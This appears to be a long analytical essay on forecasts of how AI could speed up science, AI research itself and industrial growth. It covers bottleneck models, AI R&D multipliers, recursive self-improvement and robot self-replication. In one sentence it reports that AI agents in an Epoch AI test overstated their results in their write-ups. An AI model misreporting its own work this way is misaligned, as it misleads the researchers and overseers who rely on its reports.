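Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in biology in one year, but he is open to a thousand years' worth in 5–10 years, which is at least as fast on average. He holds both views because he thinks of experiments as a fixed delay. Some have to be done in sequence, at the speed cells grow, and more intelligence can't shorten that. Once the delay has passed, there's no obvious limit to how many lines of work can finish together.

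In a LessWrong discussion of Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, a commenter objected that Amodei seems to hold AI near the level of the best humans for the whole 5–10 years. Amodei does expect AI to improve itself, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine because other limits constrain what more intelligence can achieve. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how tight those limits are.

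### Benjamin Jones's bottlenecks

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones gives a way to calculate an answer to Amodei's question. He describes research as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. A laboratory with a fixed budget divides its money between machines and people to make progress as fast as possible. The speedup from AI depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how much a slow task holds up the others. This last factor is the elasticity of substitution in another form, and his central case corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

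About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, and people kept doing the rest, research would be only 2.25 times as fast. That estimate is generous because it assumes the same improvement in microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI can improve only half of the non-labour tasks, research would be 1.44 times as fast.

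Automating more of the human tasks increases the speedup much more. This table gives the speedup for Jones's central case and his case with weaker bottlenecks, assuming machines are infinitely productive at all the tasks they do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Speedup, elasticity 0.5 | Speedup, elasticity 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 8 |
| 50% | 9 | 27 |
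| 75% | 36 | 216 |
| 90% | 225 | 3,375 |

In the central case, a tenfold speedup is impossible until AI does a little over half of what human researchers now do, however productive it is at those tasks. Beyond that point, the required gain in machine productivity falls quickly, from about 100-fold when AI does 60% of human tasks to about tenfold at 80% and 4.5-fold at 100%. Jones therefore thinks the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how clever it is. Amodei's country of geniuses would not bring a tenfold speedup if more than half of researchers' work had to happen away from a computer.

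These are initial speedups per dollar spent. As in the idea production function, they fade if progress makes further progress harder, which Jones thinks is usually the case.

Jones's model also lets us compare the two previous arguments. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at the 70% of research that MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as cognitive, and the elasticity is 0.5. In the model, research speeds up about 11-fold, because the laboratory can spend the salaries it saves on more equipment and physical work. If the supply of equipment and physical work can't expand, research speeds up only 3.3-fold. So even unlimited thinking would speed research up at most about tenfold, and only if laboratories could buy more equipment and physical work quickly.

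The evidence for an elasticity of 0.5 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found bottlenecks in every field, with the median close to Jones's central case. However, the study measured the effect of differences between people on a research team, and Jones is applying it to differences between machines. He adds an informal test. A computer can do in a minute a calculation for economists that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that much faster. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a similar case. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experiments would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match what it did in one year, but Jones points out that drug design as a whole has not sped up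 very much.

Both descriptions of AlphaFold are fair, and they show where Amodei and Jones disagree. AlphaFold does one task, whereas Amodei has in mind "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including choosing experiments and telling people which ones to run, rather than a tool for analysing data. In Jones's terms, this automates nearly all the tasks except the experiments that people still carry out on AI's instructions. Whether those people become the bottleneck depends on how many experiments a much better scientist would need. Amodei expects far fewer, and past data on ordinary research teams can't settle whether he's right.

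### Fast sciences and slow ones

Almost all the work in pure mathematics and software design is thinking, so in Jones's model a very capable AI could speed these fields up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments, so the gain there could be modest. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the same pattern but disagree with Jones about what it means for the overall speedup.

Suppose that half of research speeds up a hundredfold and the other half 1.44-fold. People can't easily replace medicines with theorems, so the overall speedup would be less than the simple average of about 50. If the economy combines the results of different fields the way Jones thinks research combines tasks, it would be about 2.8. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields then hold back the economy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni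 and Castellacci, 2026) summarises a less pessimistic 2026 result from Tom Davidson and colleagues. In the Davidson team's model of innovation across linked fields, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough.

Drug trials are the standard example of a slow stage. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) quote him in *AI in Science* but warn that trials and experiments could hold down overall productivity for a long time. They also discount forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who may be too optimistic and benefit from optimism when they raise money. The same caution applies to Amodei's forecasts.

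Amodei makes a reasonable argument that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. If AI designed drugs with large effects, he thinks, a typical drug could take about a year even with trials included, a tenfold speedup on Hassabis's figure. Larger effects wouldn't speed up trials of drugs against ageing, whose benefits take decades to appear, unless researchers found an early sign in the body that reliably predicted those benefits.

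Agrawal and colleagues split scientific work into four stages: choosing a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. AI has helped most with design, for example through AlphaFold, and less with choosing questions. It also does better in fields with plenty of data, such as much of biology, than in physics, where new theories start from rare observations that don't fit the old ones. In their model, they assume without showing it that human judgement will remain indispensable in some stages for about ten years, and this caution affects the growth rates they consider. They would call a doubling of long-run growth, from 2% to 4%, transformational.

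Some early evidence on whole fields comes from a 2026 study by Hao and others, reported by Bazzichi and colleagues, of scientific papers published since 1980. Natural scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and the range of topics under study narrowed by 4.6%. The threefold gap doesn't show that progress tripled, because the scientists who adopted AI may have been more productive anyway, and papers are a poor measure of ideas. The narrowing matters more for the idea production function, because people who crowd into the same topics duplicate more of each other's work, which would push λ down as AI effort grows.

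AI can also spread research across more subjects. Hill and Stein (2026) found that after the release of AlphaFold 2, basic research increased on proteins whose structure had been unknown, compared with proteins whose structure was already known. Bazzichi and colleagues also describe this study. AlphaFold 2 supplied missing data, whereas many other tools work best on subjects that already have a lot of it.

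Bazzichi and colleagues give another reason why companies might not use AI to pursue the most radical ideas. In their model, a firm that combines distant fields of knowledge is less likely to succeed but earns more if it does, until a rival replaces its product. AI makes distant combinations easier for everyone, including rivals, so each success earns money for less time. As AI takes over more research tasks, firms can first become more ambitious and then, past a certain point, switch to small, safe improvements. Technology might still advance faster through more frequent small steps, but in some of their simulations its growth eventually slows.

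Jones compares these forecasts with a speedup of only 1.2 to 1.5 times. He says productivity growth of about 1.8% a year since 1870 was enough to produce technologies that people then could hardly have imagined. Over the next 150 years, growth at that rate would make living standards about 15 times as high as today's. At 2.6% a year, a speedup of 1.4 times, they would be almost 50 times as high.

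## Multipliers for AI research itself

Most AI research happens on a computer, so by Benjamin Jones's reasoning it is one of the fields that AI could speed up most. It also differs from other fields because its successes produce better AI systems to do further research. MacAskill and Moorhouse left this feedback loop out of their conservative case. Forecasters who include it measure its effect with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI's help than with human researchers alone. If the multiplier is 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would have in five weeks without AI.

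Some published multipliers are in the thousands or higher, far above the tenfold speedup that forecasters call explosive growth. But they apply to progress in AI software, and economic growth could be modest even with a large multiplier.

### Turning human years into months

The best-known estimates are in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), one of the supporting documents for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI surpasses people at every kind of thinking by the end of 2027. They start from a "superhuman coder" in March 2027, an AI that a company can run as 30 times as many agents as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. They assume that the company gets no more computing power for training after that, so all further progress must come from better software.

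For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it alone, with a fixed staff and a fixed supply of chips, then divided that time by the multiplier.

| Milestone already reached | Multiplier | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of 0 | 0.3 years |
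| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | | |

Take the step that starts from a superhuman AI researcher, which is as good as the best human researcher but faster and available in many copies. People alone would need 19 years to get from there to a superintelligent researcher. At a multiplier of 25, 19 years shrink to nine months, and at 250 they shrink to four weeks. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the step, so the answer lies in between. If it rises by the same percentage with every human-year of work completed, the calendar time is

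$$T = \frac{19}{25} \times \frac{1 - 25/250}{\ln(250/25)} \approx 0.30 \text{ years}$$

or about three and a half months, which matches the published figure. The same formula gives 0.16 years for the step to artificial superintelligence, and that matches too. Adding up the medians, 118 years of human research fit into about nine months. (Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the whole period is about a year, because medians of uncertain quantities don't simply add.)

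They give an 80% range of 0.04 to 56 years for the three-and-a-half-month step. The 56 looks like a typo for 5.6, because dividing 380 human-only years by the same average multiplier gives about six years, and their summary puts the late end of the range for this milestone at 2034. Even with that correction, the range would run from about two weeks to about six years.

### Where the numbers come from

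The 19 years are extrapolated from two guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that, at the 2025 pace of research, it would take about ten years to build an AI as good as the median researcher at a leading company, and another five to match the best one. Those five years raise the total research done by half, from 10 years' worth to 15. By definition, the superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median. If equal gains in ability require equal proportional increases in research, the total has to rise by half twice more, to 22.5 and then about 34, which takes another 19 years. If they had guessed ten years instead of five for the step from median to best, the 19 would have been 60. Their range for that step was 1 to 25 years, which gives a range of roughly 2 to 390 in place of the 19.

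Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make AI research 5 times faster. Writing code would become perhaps 100 times faster, but running experiments and deciding what to try next would not. They listed ways faster coding might still help, such as catching bugs before they waste an experiment, and guessed a range for each. Multiplying the ranges gave 5.8, and they settled on 5, which they called "just a guess".

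The same method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. This seemed too high to them, so they turned to surveys and arrived at 25 in two ways.

One estimate starts from a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. Their median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of their computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies uses more computing power. From that, they estimated that a staff working 30 times as fast on the same chips would make progress about seven times as fast. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for every worker being as good as the best, then roughly halved the result because copies of one system share the same blind spots. The final multiplier is 26, and it would have been about twice as large with the poll's 60%.

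The other method starts with an earlier survey of five current or former employees of AI companies. They were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every colleague, each working at 30 times human speed. Their estimates of how fast AI progress would then go ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this because about half of AI progress comes from extra computing power, which the copies would not supply. They then multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill and got 24.

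They were surprised that the two routes agreed. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use a 2.5 from one survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The 250 also comes from that survey. The friends' median view was that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if everyone chose experiments as well as its best researcher rather than its median one. Two such steps multiply progress by about ten, and ten times 25 is 250. The 2,000 extends the same reasoning, with a reduction for diminishing returns.

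Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge all this and describe some of the inputs as wild guesses. But their simulation varies only the human-only years and holds the multipliers fixed, so the calendar ranges are too narrow. If the multipliers for the 19-year step were 5 and 50 instead of 25 and 250, that step would take 18 months. They also consulted three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, who expected the step to take 11.5 human-only years but a full calendar year. That implies an average multiplier of about 12, compared with about 64 in the original forecast.

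Human years are also an odd unit for the last step, because nobody can observe what a fixed staff would achieve in 95 years on 2027 chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that AI may eventually make discoveries that people never would, which would make the multiplier infinite. In their scenario the multiplier reaches a million by 2035, and they suggest treating this as a rough average over fields where AI is a thousand times faster and fields where people would make no progress.

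### A year of revisions

Eight months later, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, replaced these estimates with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), a single simulation of the whole path from today's AI to superintelligence. With median settings, it puts the arrival of the superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the timeline model behind AI 2027 did.

About two of those years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before that milestone, partly because the group had found an error. The old timeline model inadvertently assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In an idea production function, faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the growth rate gradually falls back. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the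 computing power that experiments need added about another. The group reported that rebuilding the model had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

The new model also gives a slower median path from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. In the AI 2027 version, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so progress kept speeding up. The new version includes a scenario where AI improves only at research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, though doublings get faster in 38% of simulations. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. His own estimate, after adjusting for things the model leaves out, is 30%.

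By April 2026 the forecasts had moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) brought forward Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. One reason for the change was that the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need from three years to one.

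Kokotajlo trusts the model less to predict how fast progress will be after automation than to predict when automation will happen. He wrote in December that disputes over how to model that speed mattered more than evidence about any single input, and that he expected little such evidence within a year.

### When progress feeds on itself

Economists have tried to replace the guessed multipliers with a condition that data could test. In 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, the condition is that doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. If it does, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, who can then double the quality again.

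Researchers use *r* for the number of times software quality doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so that the amount of research per month is proportional to software quality. Each doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| *r* | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes four months |
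|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 10 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 13 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2 years |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 8 years |

When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, as in Kremer's model of population. When *r* is below 1, progress slows down. Over the first ten doublings, though, values just above and just below 1 give similar results. Even with an *r* of 0.8, software still becomes a thousand times better within a decade if the first doubling is fast enough.

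The AI 2027 forecast's median case implied an *r* of about 4. Tom Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and had fallen to 1.2 by the time AI 2027 came out. The December 2025 model's median, in which each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, corresponds to an *r* of about 0.8.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as better software. Davidson mainly measures how much less computing power new algorithms need to match old results, and doubles his estimate to allow for abilities that old algorithms didn't have. Kokotajlo and Lifland think doubling isn't enough. They argue that an old algorithm might never gain some abilities, however much computing power it used, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would never play as well as the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years.

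Ege Erdil, a co-author of the review of explosive growth, and Matthew Barnett think *r* is lower, near or below 1, once you count the experiments and data that research needs. They also think any self-sustaining burst would end before software became ten times as efficient. People also disagree about how much more efficient software can get. The default settings in Epoch AI's GATE let it become up to 10,000 times as efficient as today, about 13 doublings, while Davidson's older model allows up to a trillion times, or 40 doublings.

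In March 2025 Davidson estimated that AI researchers would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten. 80,000 Hours illustrates the smaller figure with the number of AI workers that a given set of chips can run, which has more than tripled each year. Three years of that growth in one year would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million.

### Loops outside software

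Better AI could also design better chips and earn money to buy more of them. 80,000 Hours finds stronger evidence for this hardware loop than for the software one, because each doubling of investment in chips has produced roughly five times as much computing power. The hardware loop is slower because companies have to build factories before they can use a better design.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) puts these loops into one growth model. Research in one field makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy spends more on research. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In one simulation where software research is fully automated and AI does 5% of the work in other sectors, output reaches infinity within six years.

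The result assumes full automation of software research, which is a very demanding premise even though the 5% sounds modest. The six-year figure is not a forecast of when that premise will be met. The result does show that a software loop slightly too weak to sustain itself can still become explosive when other weak loops add to it.

Recursive self-improvement is the process by which AI speeds up the development of better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adds together two effects of better software on the flow of new improvements. Suppose software becomes 1% more efficient. This changes the flow directly, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder, and increases it indirectly, because AI becomes better at research. If the direct effect is 0.4% and the indirect effect is 0.5%, the flow rises by 0.9%. Growth is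 the flow divided by the level of efficiency, which has risen by 1%, so growth falls slightly. If the indirect effect were 0.7% instead, the flow would rise by 1.1% and growth would speed up with no extra people or chips.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, even full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because each round of progress may be smaller than the last. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine smarter than any person could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

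They also estimated where the loop stands now, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that it is rising. The 9% comes from reported gains in engineers' output, which are a weak measure, so the gap between 9% and 15% is very uncertain.

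### More copies or better copies

In *r*, many weak researchers are as good as a few strong ones. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research institute GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much of that work each chip can do.

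Neither efficiency nor capability gains are enough alone. If only efficiency improves, AI can do ever more of the tasks it already handles, but the tasks left to people limit research output. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, unlimited AI on half of the tasks would raise output about sixfold, because the human researchers can all move to the other half. At 80% of tasks, the limit is about 60-fold. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them.

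An explosion therefore needs the returns to both kinds of progress to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns to capability at 3.45, from METR's data on task lengths, and the returns to efficiency at 1.07. The 95% ranges for both extend well below 1, and software progress explodes in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Published estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it happens in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

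This could be consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop is too weak, because they ask whether the feedback is strong enough today, while Tadepalli asks whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued.

### Chips as the limit

Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run AI researchers. Companies also need chips to test ideas, and these could run short. If AI lets a company do 30 times as much research work with the same number of chips for experiments, each hour of work has a thirtieth as much experimental computing power. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research work and experiment chips, which measures how easily one can replace the other.

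In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well research work and computing power can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two were good substitutes under their basic formula, but poor substitutes under one that accounted for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. The result therefore depended on the choice of formula, and the dataset was very small.

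Kokotajlo and Lifland account for a shortage of chips in their multipliers but think that others exaggerate it. AI companies pay their best researchers enormous sums, which would make little sense if only chips were holding progress back. This is good evidence that talent matters now, but weaker evidence about a company with 30 times as much talent and no more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithms have historically improved alongside growing computing power, and that electricity and money could limit the supply of computing power.

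OpenAI also expects chips to matter more later. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company's researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. OpenAI said the increase coincided with wider use of its coding agents and more available computing power, so we can't tell how much of it came from the agents.

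### What AI researchers' own agents can do

OpenAI has released the most detailed figures on how far a leading company has automated its research. Its *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 35% for launching one and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks.

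These percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, not all research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks they choose. If the 46% applied to a researcher's whole job, and agents did that part instantly, research would go about 1.9 times as fast.

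A survey of OpenAI's research staff suggests a similar number. The company asked what share of their team's people they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. A team that does equally well with 60% of its people gets about 1.7 times as much from each. In a separate question about the team's computing power, the median answer was 30%. The smaller share fits the view that computing power is the scarcer input. The answers are hypothetical, and they may be biased because the respondents work for the company that makes the agents.

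People still came up with most of the important ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited humans with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of those who worked on the initial training said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

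OpenAI's use of AI agents has grown much more than its overall progress has sped up. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that agents' working time rose 11-fold, to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. On an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024, and the two figures cover different periods and versions of the index.

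At 14 points a year, Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% per point would multiply the productivity of AI research by 3.3 each year, and their threshold of 15% would multiply it by seven. Either rate is hard to reconcile with a 17% increase in the pace of progress, unless the reported gains are too high or are mostly offset by scarce chips and new ideas becoming harder to find. Progress may also lag behind productivity, because a model released in November reflects months of earlier research.

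Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could invent a new way of training models, the part of research that OpenAI's staff still do mostly themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The comparison was a method that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The agents' best result achieved 15% of that method's improvement, and their write-ups overstated the results.

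This result comes from one method and a small number of models, so a different target might have given a different result. But it fits OpenAI's evidence that agents carry out research much better than they direct it. Help Net Security reports that agents at OpenAI were still rarely doing high-level planning in August. This corresponds to the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland's superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, which accounts for the increase in their multiplier from 5 to 25.

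### From tasks to algorithms to the economy

AI usually speeds up research, and the economy, by less than it speeds up individual tasks, though people often quote the speedup on a task as if it applied to all three. Suppose AI makes 80% of a research team's work ten times faster and doesn't help with the remaining 20%. A project that took 100 days now takes 8 days for the part AI speeds up and 20 for the rest, or 28 days in all, so the team is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI cut the 80% to no time at all, the project would still take 20 days, and the team would be five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

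Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the law assumes a fixed list of tasks. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the pace of research, even if half the team's time still went to running them at the old speed, because the team would learn more from each one. They are right, so 3.6 is not a ceiling. But this matters only if AI is better than people at choosing experiments, and the evidence for a large gain there is their survey of eight friends.

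If we generously assume that algorithms also improve 3.6 times as fast, with no shortage of chips, AI as a whole still speeds up by less than that. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of AI progress comes from extra computing power, and that half continues at its old pace. AI as a whole therefore improves 2.3 times as fast, the average of 3.6 and 1.

The economy would speed up by even less, at least while people still do the physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, automating all cognitive work raises output by 19% if that work is a third of the economy. Suppose that gain would otherwise take twenty years. If it arrives 2.3 times as fast, which assumes that businesses adopt AI as quickly as it improves, it takes a little under nine. World growth during that time would be about 5.0% a year instead of 3.9%, and would fall back to 3% eleven years sooner.

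## How fast automated industry could copy itself

If machines did the physical work as well as the thinking, growth would depend on how quickly they could make more machines. Some forecasters have estimated this from the cost and output of factories, robots and power stations. Assuming full automation and today's technology, they mostly estimate that physical output would double every one to three years, growing 26% to 100% a year.

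### Tenfold output from human workers

People would probably keep doing manual work for some time after AI had taken over office work. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note they call rough, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) guess that AI could raise physical output about tenfold during this period with human workers. Workers would carry cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories around what it learned. The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three gains together.

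| Gain | Size | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Workers as good as the best | 2× | In studies of mostly manual jobs, workers three standard deviations above the mean produce 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average |
| Firms as well run as the best | 3× | Firms two standard deviations above the mean are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive |
| Office workers moving to manual jobs | 2× | None |

The first two rows use real data, but they overlap, because a firm's productivity depends partly on how good its workers are. The third assumes that doubling the number of workers doubles output. If the workers share the same machines, the production function with exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 gives a rise of only 62%. Combining that figure with the low-end estimates from the studies in the first two rows gives a total gain of about 4.4-fold.

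Either figure is a one-time gain in the level of output, because there is a limit to how well people can work. A forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the tenfold rise could come within a few years. Spread over five years, it would mean growth of 58% a year, which would look explosive but would be temporary.

### Robots that make robots

Growth could continue if robots then replaced the workers and built more robots. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long a doubling would take if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies.

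One estimate compares the value factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion using $5.4 trillion of capital, so they would need about two years to produce as much as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less, because automated factories could run all night and AI might manage them better. But the ratio leaves out the mines and power stations that manufacturing also needs.

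The other estimate starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one to two years because building new robot factories quickly would be expensive, then shorten it to about a year because AI would remove the cost of human thinking. They trust this method less, and it depends on several large corrections that happen to cancel out.

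The main text concludes that robots would at first double in about a year, while the appendix's final estimate is "a few years". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled in about two years when demand was high. Those industries could hire human workers and buy from the rest of the economy, so they are evidence that factories can expand this fast, but not that robots could do it alone.

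Robots would also get cheaper to make. If the cost of all the machinery involved halved, the same output would buy twice as much of it and the growth rate would double. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on how fast robot costs fall, so they borrowed from other industries. Costs halve after production doubles one to 2.5 times in computer hardware, and two to ten times in energy. They use three doublings for the economy as a whole and settle on one to five for robots. If the first doubling takes a year, the time for ten doublings (a thousandfold increase) is as follows:

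| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| Costs never fall | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the eventual limit on how fast robots could double in number. In ideal conditions, fruit flies can double in about a day and rats in about six weeks. Some bacteria take hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think bacteria may be too simple to build anything complicated, whereas flies have brains. They conclude that robot doubling times could fall to days or weeks.

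This is only an analogy. It shows that physics allows a small, complicated thing to copy itself quickly. But laboratory flies eat food that people prepare, and they don't have to mine ore or make chips.

Davidson and Hadshar also estimate the limit by extending the cost curve. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots exist, and they estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 of them. Over that billionfold expansion, the doubling time falls to a few hours in their middle case and to less than a second in their aggressive case. But only robots could expand that much. Factories and power stations start from a much larger base, and by the note's figures world energy use could rise only 1,000 to 10,000 times. Over that range, with costs halving every three doublings, the doubling time falls from a year to between two and a half and five weeks.

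### Following the whole supply chain

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a physicist at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), replaces the factory ratio with data on every industry. His work isn't entirely independent of the earlier estimate, since Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the ratio. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The row for aluminium, for instance, shows how much of it goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and his 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe 2017 and cover about 400 industries. Companion tables give the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

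Binder uses these to calculate the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it. A toy economy with two industries shows the idea.

Suppose the only goods are steel and machines. One machine can either make a tonne of steel a year or assemble four new machines a year, and each new machine takes a tonne of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year. With 100 machines, the stock grows fastest when 80 make steel and 20 assemble. The 80 produce 80 tonnes, just enough for the 80 new machines that the 20 can assemble. Ten old machines wear out, so the stock grows by 70% a year. A 50–50 split would produce only 50 tonnes of steel, and growth would fall to 40%.

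With hundreds of industries, the same condition is

$$x = Ax + Dx + g\,Kx$$

where *x* lists the output of every industry. *Ax* is the part that industries use up in production, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *K* is the equipment needed per unit of output, so *gKx* is the new equipment for an economy growing at rate *g*. The von Neumann growth rate is the largest *g* for which some mix of industries balances this equation. In the toy, *g* is 0.7. Binder's rates compound continuously, so the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.7, or about a year.

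*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a technical series, estimates that the US economy would grow at a rate of 0.61 per year, doubling in 14 months, if labour were free and equipment worked as much as it does now. The result doesn't depend much on using American data, since coarser tables give 0.54 for both the United States and the average of 16 rich countries. Germany is slowest at 0.39, a doubling time of 21 months.

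### From six months to three years

Binder then adds the costs that the first calculation leaves out, one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in months.

| | Equipment used as now | Factories open day and night | Every machine running every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Plus costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
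| Plus construction delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Plus people consuming some of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

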